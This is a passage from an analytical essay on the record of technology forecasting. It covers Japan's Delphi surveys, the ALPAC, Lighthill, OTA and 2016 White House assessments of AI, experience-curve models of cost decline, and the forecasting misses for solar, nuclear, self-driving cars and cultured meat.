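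The 70% figure is based on lenient scoring. A topic counts as partly realised if some of its contents have come about, or if it looks realised from some points of view. The assessors also did not compare the expected year with the actual one, because the actual year is often hard to determine. A forecast for 1985 that came true in 2005 therefore counts as a success.

Forecasts of drugs that stop cancer from spreading show how much the missing dates matter. The second survey expected an effective method by 1993, the third by 1999 or 2003, the fourth by 2002 or 2005, and the fifth by 2007 or 2011. The ninth moved the date to 2023. All the old forecasts now count as failures, but they would all count as successes if somebody found a method in 2040.

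One AI topic was marked generously. In 1992 the experts expected AI that mimics the brain's thought process by 2017. By the end of 2009 assessors had marked it as partly realised, so Yokoo lists it among 13 topics that came true more than five years early. None of the 13, which also include applying an understanding of ageing to anti-ageing therapy, was fully realised. The exercise that included this assessment also produced the survey with no AI topics.

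A stricter measure counts only topics that had been fully realised 20 years after each survey. The figures come from the Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey*. The last column gives the share of topics that the original experts expected to be realised relatively soon.

| Survey | Assessed in | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised | Expected soon |
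|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 24% |
| 2nd | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 32% |
| 3rd | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 27% |
| 4th | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% | 13% |
| 5th | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 2% |

The fall in the strict rate from 28% to 10% may reflect a change in the topics rather than worse forecasting. The fifth survey had almost no easy, near-term topics. From the third survey onwards, the committees also wrote more topics about explaining a phenomenon or about widespread use. The institute notes that widespread use is hard to judge and is often rated "partly realised".

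Even the strict rate is a poor measure of how well the respondents forecast. It measures the share of topics that came true, and the committees chose those topics. The rate would have been the same if every respondent had written random dates. To test the respondents, NISTEP would have to compare their dates with the actual ones, or check whether the topics they expected first arrived first. Yokoo reports some evidence of the second kind, since topics that experts expected early were generally more likely to come true.

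Cuhls calls it "nonsense" to judge foresight as prediction, because foresight is supposed to shape the future. If a government reads a forecast and stops funding the technology as a result, the forecast has failed but the foresight may have worked. This is a fair defence of the surveys as a planning tool, but it also means that nobody can use the 70% figure to defend them as forecasts.

A newer assessment, reported in Kurogi and Yokoo's *Evaluation of long-term perspectives on S&T* (2023), gave much the same result. It looked at topics about 20 years after the surveys that contained them. The Institute for Future Engineering did the underlying work, summarised in its *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022). The work covered 1,596 topics: all 1,065 from the seventh survey, 384 that appeared only in the sixth, and 147 from the fifth that assessors had previously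 marked as unrealised.

The procedure was more careful this time. Researchers first looked for public evidence, such as press releases and news reports, that each topic had come true. They then sent unclear cases to NISTEP's network of experts, and specialists in each field reviewed the verdicts. About 70% of the topics were again fully or partly realised. The evaluation still gave partial credit, including to topics with unclear wording that had been realised "to some degree", and its categories did not record whether the forecast date was right.

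### Dolly and the missing minority

In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult's body cell. Japanese experts had just answered the sixth survey, which asked when such cloning would be possible in livestock, and their combined answer was 2015. Yokoo writes that Dolly "somewhat preceded" the forecast, though the difference was 18 years. The first survey, in 1971, came much closer, as its experts expected a similar technique for laboratory animals by 2000.

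Yokoo blames the median, which can hide a minority with better foresight. If 20 out of 100 experts had said 1998 and the other 80 had given dates spread evenly between 2005 and 2025, the median would be about 2013 and the lower quartile would be 2006. A reader who saw only these figures could not tell that a fifth of the panel expected cloning within a year or so.

Yokoo does not say whether anyone on the real panel gave an early date for cloning, so the experts may all have been wrong. A case from 1986 is better evidence. A few months before physicists discovered high-temperature superconductors, some respondents to a Japanese survey suggested that a breakthrough in superconductivity might come soon. Yokoo and Koshiba report that these comments had no effect on the combined result.

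For the 2015 survey, NISTEP tried to keep such opinions by basing its analysis on the first round, before respondents had seen each other's answers. It still ran a second round, and Yokoo and Koshiba compared the two. The expected date changed for about a fifth of the topics, typically moving two or three years later. The range of answers narrowed for about half of the topics, as respondents who had given very early or very late dates moved toward the middle, much as in RAND's experiments.

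Skipping the second round keeps the early answers in the data, but a first-round median can hide them just as effectively. Readers would need to see the whole distribution, and preferably the reasons for the unusual dates. RAND had collected such reasons in 1964. In its account of the 2024 survey, NISTEP again describes the Delphi's purpose as bringing the experts' views together.

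## Technology assessments of AI for governments, 1966 to 2016

While Japan's planners surveyed experts about the next 30 years, officials in the United States and Britain more often asked for assessments of AI to help them decide whether to fund it. Two early assessments led to deep funding cuts. Both examined closely what researchers had achieved but contained much less about where the work might lead.

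### The ALPAC report on machine translation

By the mid-1960s American agencies had spent about $20 million over ten years on machine translation and related work. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences formed a committee to advise the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation, which were funding the work. The resulting report, *Language and Machines* (1966), is better known as the ALPAC report, after the committee's initials.

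The committee first examined the market for translation. The government spent about $13 million a year on it and had no shortage of translators. One federal service had 4,000 translators under contract but used about 300 in an average month. The service charged $16 per 1,000 English words, while the Air Force spent $36 per 1,000 Russian words on machine translations that people corrected. The Air Force's translations were worse and took 109 days on average.

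Four computer systems also translated the same Russian article on space biology. One translated guinea pigs as "maritime piglets", and another translated cells from various tissues as "cages of different fabrics". In a separate test with physics texts, people who read uncorrected machine translations were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

The committee concluded that no machine had translated general scientific text without human help, and that "none is in immediate prospect". It thought a sudden success very unlikely but did not rule one out. Victor Yngve, a researcher at MIT, told the committee that fully automatic translation would come some day, but that it required basic knowledge nobody had yet, and that it was "anybody's guess" when anyone would have it.

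The committee wanted the government to keep funding research on language and computers as a science. Its chairman suggested $2.5 million to $3 million a year, because the academy's reviewers feared that agencies would read the report as a reason to stop everything. Hutchins (1996) points out that most of the funded research on language processing at the time was machine translation, so cuts to translation affected the whole field. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a few American institutions were still working on machine translation. According to the translation company Pangeanic, some research continued, for example at Wayne State University.

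The committee was right about the near future, since machines took about another 50 years to translate ordinary text reliably. Its economic argument has held up less well, because it judged demand by what agencies were already buying. The committee knew that one programme of free translations received five times as many requests as it could meet, but dismissed this, arguing that demand for almost anything free is insatiable. Free translation became the main use of the technology. By 2016 Google was translating more than 100 billion words a day, most of which nobody would have paid a person to translate.

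### Lighthill's survey of British AI research

By the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council worried that AI research was not delivering what researchers had promised, according to *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025), a short history for the Royal Society. The main centres, Edinburgh and Sussex, also wanted expensive American computers. The council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician with no background in AI, for an independent opinion. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) found in the archives that the council had steered Lighthill beforehand, which made his opinion less independent than it looked. Lighthill spent 39 days on the work and charged £491.40.

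The council published his survey with other scientists' replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill saw real if disappointing progress in advanced automation for industry and science, and in computer models of the brain and mind. He objected to the work that was supposed to connect these two areas. He called it "building robots", a term he also used for programs without bodies, such as those that played chess or moved imaginary blocks around a table. He doubted that AI was a single field without a successful connection between the two areas.

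Lighthill's main explanation for the disappointments was the combinatorial explosion, the very fast growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. If a chess player has 30 possible moves each turn, a program looking four turns ahead has about 810,000 sequences to consider, and one looking eight turns ahead has about 656 billion. Programs worked only when people had supplied a great deal of knowledge about the particular problem, which was useless for other problems. A general-purpose program seemed to him "as remote as ever".

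Lighthill forecast that AI would break up over the next 25 years, as automation moved closer to engineering and brain modelling closer to psychology and biology. He expected robot building to lose prestige and then money. Some scientists had written to him that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000, and he rightly did not believe them. He considered anything after 2000 too uncertain to mention or to influence research decisions.

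Much of this came true. In 1986 Lighthill told an interviewer that AI had developed "very much as I forecast", and by the 1990s speech recognition, computer vision and robotics were largely separate fields. His technical judgements were less reliable. He thought that machine reading of handwriting was "completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s American banks were using neural networks to read cheques. He also noted that chess masters easily beat the best programs. In 1997, at the end of his 25-year forecast period, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion using the approach he had described, which combined fast search with a scoring rule that people had designed.

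Lighthill's forecast about funding is hard to credit to foresight, because he made it to the organisation that controlled the funding. Bushell writes that money for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly after the report. Gordon and Helmer had described this kind of self-fulfilling forecast in 1964.

The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied that Lighthill had misunderstood what Lighthill called robot building, which was basic research aimed at finding the mechanisms that can produce intelligent behaviour. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote that Lighthill's categories would make most AI researchers "lose intellectual contact" with him immediately, as Agar reports.

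Sutherland's objection looks stronger now that a single language model can translate, write programs and answer medical questions. But the neural networks behind these models partly descend from the brain modelling that Lighthill wanted to keep. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, an Edinburgh researcher who sided with Lighthill, was then supervising Geoffrey Hinton, a student who became a pioneer of neural networks.

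### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

The United States Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, partly to avoid relying on the president's agencies for technical advice. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw it. Congressional committees asked for studies, and OTA's staff carried them out with outside advisers. The staff usually set out several policy options without recommending one.

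The Office of Technology Assessment's *Information Technology R&D* (1985) is a typical example. Two House committees wanted to know whether American research in computing and communications was still healthy, given growing foreign competition. OTA appointed an advisory panel and held workshops on four technologies, including AI. Eleven people from universities, companies, a NASA laboratory and DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, attended the AI workshop in October 1983. OTA took sole responsibility for the report, so the advisers did not have to agree with it or with each other.

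Unlike Lighthill, who was an outsider, nearly everyone at OTA's workshop worked in AI or funded it. They were still wary of the claims companies were making.

### What OTA expected of AI in 1985

The AI study is part of the chapter *Selected Case Studies in Information Technology Research and Development*. OTA defined AI by its goals of making computers that could act independently in complex situations, use ordinary language, show common sense and learn from experience. The products on sale were much more modest, such as programs that let people question a database in English and vision systems that inspected parts in factories.

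Expert systems attracted the most interest. These programs applied "if-then" rules that engineers had drawn from long interviews with a specialist. According to OTA, the method suited tasks that took an expert between a few minutes and a few hours, required no common sense and could be written in fewer than 2,000 rules. Even on these tasks, the program was usually slower than the expert. OTA listed ten well-known expert systems, but only four were in routine use.

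The analysts expected later systems to give medical advice, help with repairs, search for minerals, advise investors and teach. They quoted two market research firms that expected the AI industry's sales to grow by roughly 45% to 60% a year for a decade.

| Expectation in the 1985 study | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI sales rise from about $70 million in 1983 to between $2.5 billion and $8.5 billion by the early 1990s (market research firms) | The boom ended in the late 1980s. Of the three companies selling special computers for AI, Lisp Machine went bankrupt in 1987 and Symbolics in 1993. |
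| Expert systems improve gradually, but need breakthroughs to become much more useful | Correct. Companies found large sets of rules expensive to maintain. |
| Speech recognition makes some progress within ten years | Correct. Programs for dictating at a natural pace went on sale in 1997. |
| Industry draws researchers away from universities | Correct, and more so since the 2010s. |
| If AI disappoints its funders, they may withdraw abruptly | Correct. DARPA cut its AI spending sharply from 1987. |

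OTA's own expectations held up much better than the ones it quoted from market researchers, but they were also safer. For example, OTA expected "some progress" in speech recognition, which would have been hard to get wrong.

On human-level ability, the analysts wrote that machines able to adapt to conditions their designers had not anticipated were "speculative", and that existing ideas were an inadequate basis for them. The report's *Introduction and Summary* says few computer scientists doubted that "sometime in the next century" computers would behave in ways that people in 1985 would have called intelligent. This was correct, but a hundred-year range was too wide for Congress to plan around.

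OTA's analysts discussed the replacement of people in skilled work, the risk of relying on automated systems, and the effect of AI on how people see themselves. They treated these as ethical questions for researchers and did not estimate how large the effects might be. This was reasonable because Congress had asked about the health of American research, but OTA never went on to study in equal depth what advanced AI would do to society.

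The analysts' account of the core of AI also leaves out neural networks, which became popular again the following year and later succeeded. It covers symbols, stored knowledge and rules. At the time, a robot cart at Stanford covered 3 to 5 metres an hour with a computer that ran a million instructions per second. The analysts estimated that to move at walking speed it would need a computer running up to 10 billion, which is less than a phone can run today, and that the cooling equipment alone might fill a room.

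### The Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

OTA also described two government programmes, one Japanese and one American, that had set deadlines for much more capable AI. Such deadlines are also forecasts, because the planners are betting that someone can build the AI by then if the money is available.

Japan's trade ministry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982, planning three stages of three to four years each. The ministry wanted computers that could reason from stored knowledge and talk with users in ordinary language. The early plans called for a machine that could make 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second, and for translation with a 100,000-word vocabulary and 90% accuracy.

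By 1992 the project's researchers had built computers that roughly reached the lower end of the speed target. Few people wanted them, because ordinary computers had become fast and cheap, and the project never delivered the planned translation and conversation systems. The ministry eventually gave the software away. American experts had correctly told OTA that the project was unlikely to meet all its goals.

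DARPA's Strategic Computing programme began in 1983 with a five-year budget of $600 million. It aimed to demonstrate major military uses within ten years: self-driving vehicles, an assistant for combat pilots and systems to help commanders manage a battle. At OTA's workshop, even DARPA's programme manager, Ronald Ohlander, described some of the goals as "extremely ambitious".

DARPA's test vehicle followed a road at about 3 km/h in 1985 and reached about 20 km/h in 1987, but the agency soon abandoned it. Robot cars first completed a long desert course in 2005, 12 years after the ten-year deadline. The pilot's assistant worked in simulators but did not enter service. The work on battle management did best and contributed to software that helped the military plan transport during the Gulf War of 1991.

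OTA's analysts had explained that such deadlines were risky because Strategic Computing needed scientific breakthroughs, and nobody could predict what these would be or when they would come. The atomic bomb and the Moon landing, they wrote, had mainly been engineering problems. The Fifth Generation results fit this explanation. Its engineers knew what to build to reach their speed goal and came close, but they had no such knowledge for language and failed.

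### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described the dilemma that a technology is easy to change only before its effects are clear. He gave the example of a British royal commission in the 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from unpaved roads. By the time people understood what cars did to cities and to the air, they had built their lives around cars.

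AI was easy to steer in 1985 because a few American universities did most of the basic research and the US government paid for much of it. But an assessor who wanted to set rules for chatbots would have had none to study, and might well have written rules for expert systems instead. By the time AI's effects were easier to study, it was harder to steer because large companies were running it in products with billions of users.

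One reply is that governments don't have to get an assessment right the first time, because they can repeat it. Collingridge put little faith in better forecasts. He wanted governments to favour decisions they could easily correct, and to look for signs that they had been wrong.

Britain later reassessed AI. The computer scientist Roger Needham had largely agreed with Lighthill in 1973, but Agar reports that in October 1982 he and a colleague recommended a "significant upgrading" of AI staff and facilities at Edinburgh. Britain's new Alvey programme, a response to the Fifth Generation, soon brought money to the field. But according to the OTA case study, many British researchers had moved to the United States by then, and new grants could not immediately bring them back.

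Repeating assessments also requires an institution that lasts. In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress closed OTA to save money. Critics had fairly complained that its studies took too long: the AI report was published 16 months after the workshop. But with the office closed, nobody would repeat the study.

### The White House report of 2016

In October 2016 the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Its staff had held public workshops and received 161 written responses from individuals and organisations. Most of the report concerned AI already in use or close to it, including self-driving cars, automated decisions about people, and weapons. A short passage covered general AI, meaning a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks.

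The officials agreed with what they called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI would not arrive for "at least decades". They concluded that worries about superintelligent machines should have little effect on current policy, arguing that the government should do almost the same things in the near term whether or not the worries were justified. In either case, they said, it should deal with existing problems of safety, security and privacy, and fund research on longer-term ones.

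The officials' evidence for the date was expert opinion. They warned that AI had a long history of overoptimistic predictions, and cited Müller and Bostrom's survey, in which half of the respondents gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2040. That survey does not support "at least decades", because its median respondent also gave a 10% chance by 2022, only six years after the White House report.

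Their argument about policy depends more than they admitted on when general AI will arrive. If it is 40 years away, a government can work on today's problems and expect to learn what it needs along the way. If there is a 10% chance of it within six years, some preparations can't wait, such as training specialists who can test advanced systems. In 2023 governments began to commission reports on advanced AI itself.

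The most useful part of the passage on general AI described signs that it was getting closer. Officials had asked researchers what the government should look for. The researchers suggested watching for systems that succeed at broader and less structured tasks, for different AI methods being combined in one system, and for progress in transfer learning, or using what a system learned from one task to do another. They recommended that a government subcommittee track such milestones and report on them regularly to senior officials.

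Tracking milestones was a practical way to update an assessment without redoing the whole study. Within four years, language models had broader abilities and were much better at transfer learning. But the administration left office three months after publishing the report, and no regular public reports on the milestones followed.

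## What semiconductors, solar power and other industries taught about forecasting

The RAND panels, the Japanese surveys and the government assessments relied mainly on expert judgement, partly because nobody had good long-run measurements of progress in AI. Makers of chips, chemicals and solar panels had recorded their costs for decades. Researchers have used these records to look for patterns and to test how well extending them would have predicted later costs.

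### Wright's law and Moore's law

In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described how aeroplanes became cheaper as factories made more of them. His formula, called Wright's law or the experience curve, is

C = C₁ × Q^(−b)

where C is the cost of one unit, Q is the number of units made so far, C₁ is the cost of the first unit, and b measures how fast the cost falls. Each time Q doubles, the cost is multiplied by 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, that number is 0.8, so every doubling cuts the cost by 20%. Ten doublings leave 0.8¹⁰ of the original cost, or about 11%. They also require about a thousand times as much production, which is why a young product gets cheaper much faster than an old one.

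Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. Researchers have since generalised Moore's law to any technology whose cost changes by a constant percentage each year:

C(t) = C(0) × (1 − r)^t

If r is 10%, a product costs about 35% of its original price after ten years. Even for chips, the percentage was not really constant. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* describes a slowdown from doubling every year to doubling every two years.

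The two laws have different implications for policy. A government can bring costs down sooner by buying more of the product if costs depend on production, but not if they depend only on time.

Wright's law also needs a forecast of production before it can give a date. For example, *From Sputnik to Starship* forecasts that launching a kilogram into orbit will cost about $300 in 2040, down from roughly $3,800 today. The forecast assumes that the mass people send into space keeps growing as fast as it has since 2010.

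### Testing the laws on past data

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested both laws and four rival formulas on cost and production records for 62 technologies, including transistors, beer and many chemicals. Each record covered 10 to 39 years. To backtest a formula, the team fitted it only to the early part of a record, forecast the later years, and checked the forecast against what happened. They repeated this from every possible starting date.

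Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two had more adjustable parameters, which led it to fit random variation in the old data. It matched past costs well but forecast so badly that the team dropped it from the final comparison.

The near-tie has an explanation, which the economist Devendra Sahal had suggested in 1979. If production grows by a constant percentage each year, it doubles at regular intervals, so a fixed percentage fall in cost per doubling becomes a fixed percentage fall per year. The cost of solar panels, for example, falls by 20% to 25% per doubling, according to *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* by the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey. Production was doubling about every three years when Nagy and colleagues wrote, which implies a fall of 7% to 9% a year, close to the long-run average of about 10%.

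Nagy and colleagues found that production grew at a roughly constant rate for almost every technology, so they could not tell from their data which law was right about the cause. The laws would give different forecasts if that growth rate changed. For example, if solar production began doubling every two years and costs fell 20% with each doubling, costs would fall by about 11% a year under Wright's law, up from 7%, while the rate of decline under Moore's law would stay the same.

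Until that happens, a forecaster gains little by checking one law against the other. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a later backtest, found that the two laws' forecasts usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

### How large an error to expect

A planner also needs to know how far off a forecast could be. Farmer and Lafond derived a formula for this in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) and checked it against thousands of past forecasts.

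They worked with the logarithm of cost, y, because a constant percentage change in cost is a constant change in its logarithm. Each year y changes by a trend μ plus a random shock n:

y(t+1) = y(t) + μ + n(t+1)

Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Shocks last, so if a shortage raises the cost by 10% this year, next year's change starts from the higher cost. We first assume that the shocks are independent and all have variance σ².

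The forecaster doesn't know μ. She estimates it by averaging the last m yearly changes, and extends that estimate, μ̂, over the next τ years. Her error is

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_τ)

The sum of the future shocks has variance σ²τ. The estimate μ̂ is an average of m changes, so its variance is σ²/m, and multiplying the mistake by τ years multiplies that variance by τ². Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add up:

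variance of the error = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from random future changes, and the τ²/m term comes from error in estimating the trend. When a forecast extends further ahead than the period covered by the data, the error in the trend estimate contributes more.

Take a technology with σ = 0.1, so that its yearly change typically differs from the trend by about ten percentage points. With ten yearly changes and a forecast ten years ahead, the variance is 0.01 × (10 + 10) = 0.2. The standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.45, and converting back from logarithms gives a factor of e^0.45, or about 1.6. If the forecast cost is $100, the actual cost will fall between about $64 and $156 roughly two-thirds of the time. For a forecast 20 years ahead from the same data, the factor is 2.2. (The forecaster has to estimate σ as well, which widens these ranges a little.)

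In practice, bad years tend to follow bad years, so Farmer and Lafond allowed a fraction θ of each year's shock to recur in the following year. Shocks then cancel out less often, and the estimated trend is less reliable because a run of bad years can be mistaken for a worse trend. With θ = 0.63, the value that best matched the errors they observed, the variance in the example rises from 0.2 to about 0.35 and the error factor from 1.6 to 1.8.

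For the backtest, they started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Costs had dropped by about 40% a year for transistors, 10% for solar panels and 2% for milk. They used six years of data at a time to forecast up to 20 years ahead, and made 6,391 forecasts. With independent shocks, the formula predicted squared errors about half as large as the real ones. With θ = 0.63, its predictions matched the real errors well at almost every forecast horizon, although more than a decade ahead costs tended to fall a little more slowly than forecast.

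Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 to match the errors, so the good match is partly a result of that choice. When they estimated θ from the cost records, they got about 0.25, which their tests rejected. Still, adjusting this single number was enough to reproduce the errors at 20 different forecast horizons at once.

They then forecast the price of solar modules (the panels without the rest of the system), which was 82 cents per watt in 2013. Extending the trend gives a 2030 price of about 15 cents in 2013 dollars, with a 95% range from about 2 cents to just over a dollar. They estimated about a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013, or about 1% if shocks are assumed to be independent.

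By 2024, Chinese manufacturers were selling modules for around 10 cents a watt, so the price had fallen faster than the central forecast but was well inside the range. A range this wide is awkward for someone deciding whether to build a factory, but 33 years of data on a product with a volatile price don't justify a much narrower one.

### Experts against curves

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares experts' cost forecasts for six energy technologies with forecasts made by extending past trends. The expert forecasts came from earlier surveys, and the model forecasts used only the data available at the time. The paper checks both against actual costs in 2019. Some of the models used Wright's law and others used Moore's law.

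The models' ranges, which were meant to contain the actual cost 90% of the time, contained it much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' middle forecasts were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. The experts had been overconfident, as RAND's students were after seeing each other's answers.

But both groups were too pessimistic, with middle forecasts above the real costs for five of the six technologies. The team thinks this is probably because public policy and market changes affected the whole energy sector at once. If so, the six results are closer to one large surprise than to six independent ones. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from one of the institutes involved, the researchers warned against concluding that models beat experts in general. They had compared few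 technologies and looked at most ten years ahead.

Experts may also hesitate to forecast what they believe. Ajay Gambhir, who studies energy and climate policy, told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they say a cost will drop 80% in ten years, even though solar costs had done so.

### Official forecasts of solar power

Official forecasters repeatedly underestimated the growth of solar power for about two decades. In 2006 the US Energy Information Administration forecast that the country would have about 0.8 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity in 2016. It had 46 times that much, according to Inside Climate News' *Solar Energy Boom Sets New Records, Shattering Expectations*. In 2010 the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, expected 294 GW worldwide by 2030, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Solar Power*. The world passed that level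 around 2016.

Forecasts of solar costs were just as far off. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections for 2010 to 2020 from nine teams whose models inform climate policy. On average, the teams projected that the cost of a solar system would fall by 2.6% a year, and none projected as much as 6%. It actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projected rate would have cut the cost by about 23%, while the actual rate cut it by about 80%. A forecast for 2020 that was published in 2010 and used plain Wright's law was far more accurate.

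Many of these teams did use Wright's law, but they assumed that costs could never fall below some floor, or that countries could only build so fast, because otherwise their models produced implausibly sudden switches to solar power. Real costs repeatedly fell below these floors, and Way and colleagues knew of no evidence to justify them.

The IEA's projections had a different flaw. Each year, its main scenario started from the latest, higher figure for new solar installations and then stayed roughly flat. The scenario assumed that governments would keep their existing policies, and the agency seems to have treated policy as the main cause of growth. Koomey pointed out that the flat projection contradicted itself, because even constant annual installations would keep raising cumulative production and making panels cheaper, which should increase demand.

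Governments and investors used the agency's scenarios as predictions. The agency reasonably replies that the scenarios only describe the consequences of given policies, but flat growth was a poor description of those consequences too. The agency did better on slower-moving quantities. In a pv magazine column on their review of its outlooks from 1993 to 2022, researchers at LUT University in Finland reported that it had been largely right about total energy demand but had badly underestimated solar.

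The IEA's *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?*, written around 2019, argued against extrapolating solar's exponential growth. New installations had been growing by 27% a year and had reached 97 GW in 2017. At that rate, they would exceed 200 GW a year in 2020 and 2,100 GW a year in 2030, far beyond any government's plans. The agency warned that without stronger policies the market might stagnate or decline.

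The world installed roughly 140 GW in 2020, less than the trend implied. For 2025 the trend implied about 660 GW, and the world installed 634 GW. The curve that the agency had considered unrealistic was off by 4% after eight years. The close match was partly luck, because Chinese developers rushed to finish projects before less generous rules took effect in mid-2025, as PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* explains.

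*Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* ("Chinese slowdown brings fall in new solar power"; Øvrebø, 2026) reports that the IEA expects 547 GW of new solar in 2026, which would be the first fall in more than a decade. Extending the 27% growth would have given more than 830 GW. The research firm BloombergNEF forecast 649 GW as late as August but had cut this to 556 GW by the end of November.

The main causes are the new Chinese rules, which make solar producers sell at much lower market prices, and grids that can't use all the solar power at midday. The IEA had been warning about obstacles like these. In 2025 it had again published a scenario with flat growth, averaging 540 GW a year to 2035, as pv magazine reported. Around 2016 Carbon Brief had noted that the forecast of flat growth might one day come true, because new technologies usually spread along an S-curve, fast at first and slower as the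 market fills up.

This hardly counts as foresight, because anyone who forecasts the end of growth every year will eventually be right. A government that had believed the IEA in 2010 would have planned for a small fraction of the solar power it got. But the optimists had no better way to predict when growth would end. The LUT researchers expected annual solar installations worldwide to reach 1,000 GW sometime between 2025 and 2030, while the IEA and BloombergNEF now expect about 650 GW in 2030.

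### The semiconductor roadmap

Chips are the most famous case of a trend that lasted, and the forecast itself helped to sustain the trend. A chip factory depends on dozens of suppliers of light sources, lenses, chemicals and measuring instruments. A sharper lens is useless until another supplier has a light-sensitive coating fine enough to match it. If each supplier guesses separately when the next generation of chips will come, some will be ready years too early and lose money, and others will delay everyone.

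In 1992 the American chip industry began writing a shared roadmap, and by the end of the decade companies from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had joined. The engineers assumed that Moore's law would continue and worked backwards from it. For each of the next 15 years, they listed how small a chip's features would have to be and what every type of equipment would have to do. They marked a requirement in red if nobody knew how to meet it.

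Researchers could see from the red entries which problems needed solving and by when. Suppliers could invest with some confidence that they would have customers. Few industries have organised a self-fulfilling forecast so deliberately. Chipmakers also tried to beat it. Early editions had a new generation due every three years, and when leading companies moved to a two-year cycle, later editions brought the dates forward.

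Moore's law is weak evidence that technologies improve steadily on their own, because thousands of people knew its schedule and worked to keep it, and they had customers who would pay for each new generation of chips.

A shared target could not overcome physical limits, however. The 2001 edition of the international roadmap projected that the fastest parts of a chip would run at almost 29 gigahertz in 2016, but a fast desktop processor that year ran at about 4 gigahertz. Clock speeds had stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s because faster chips became too hot. The number of components kept growing, and engineers used the additional ones to put several processors on each chip. The industry published the last edition of the roadmap in 2016. By then only a handful of companies could afford to make the most advanced chips, and they needed a public plan less.

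### Nuclear power, self-driving cars and cultured meat

Other industries had confident forecasts too, and missed them by years or decades.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Early 1970s: the US Atomic Energy Commission expects about 1,000 American reactors by 2000 | Just over 100 |
| Mid-2010s: Britain's Hinkley Point C reactor will open in 2023 | In 2024 its builder, EDF, expected it between 2029 and 2031 |
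| August 2016: Ford will have cars without steering wheels in a ride service by 2021 | Ford shut down its self-driving partner, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| April 2019: Elon Musk expects more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each car |
| October 2015: the Dutch team behind the first cultured burger hopes to sell one within five years | The team's company, Mosa Meat, first applied for EU approval in 2025 |
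| June 2017: the food company Hampton Creek plans to sell cultured meat by the end of 2018 | It made the first sale anywhere in December 2020, in Singapore |

The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and the first practical solar cells went into orbit on a satellite in 1958. Since then, solar modules have become more than 2,000 times cheaper, while nuclear electricity has become two or three times more expensive. Forecasters kept expecting experience to make reactors cheaper, and Farmer and Lafond report that for several decades forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

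The self-driving car companies were wrong about the date but probably right about the eventual result. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and gave more than 14 million rides in 2025. Anyone who concluded from Ford's failure that the technology would never work was also wrong.

Cultured meat, which companies grow from animal cells in steel tanks, is in a worse position. A few restaurants and shops have sold it in small quantities. In 2021 the chemical engineer David Humbird estimated that even a large, efficient factory would spend about $37 to produce each kilogram, several times the wholesale price of chicken. Florida and Alabama banned its sale in 2024.

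Most public forecasts for cars and cultured meat came from companies that needed investors. For nuclear power, the promoter was often the government. People who think cultured meat is impossible rarely publish a date for it, so the published dates, taken together, will be too early even if every forecaster is sincere.

### What separated the successes from the failures

One difference is whether the product is small, standard and made in a factory. A one-gigawatt reactor has the same capacity as two million 500-watt solar panels. Panel makers can change something on the production line, see within weeks whether it helped, and try again. Reactor builders wait a decade to see whether a change helped, and their next reactor may have a different design, site and crew. Reactor costs appear to have fallen in South Korea, which built similar reactors one after another.

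Researchers have begun using this difference to forecast technologies that are too new to have a cost curve. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues (2024) asked experts how complex a technology's parts are and how much they must be changed for each customer. They did not ask about costs, which experts forecast badly. They then looked up how fast costs had fallen for other technologies with similar ratings. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to make heat, the resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. This is promising, but the researchers knew the history of all three when they designed the test.

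Most products combine standard parts with local work, and forecasts depend heavily on how forecasters treat the two. *The structure of technological learning* shows this for electrolysers, machines that make hydrogen from water. Suppose equipment and local construction each make up half of a project's cost, and both get 20% cheaper with each doubling of production. If both improve with the world's production, ten doublings bring the total down to 11% of the original cost. If construction crews learn only from projects in their own country, which has had three doublings, the total is still 31%, even though the learning rate is the same.

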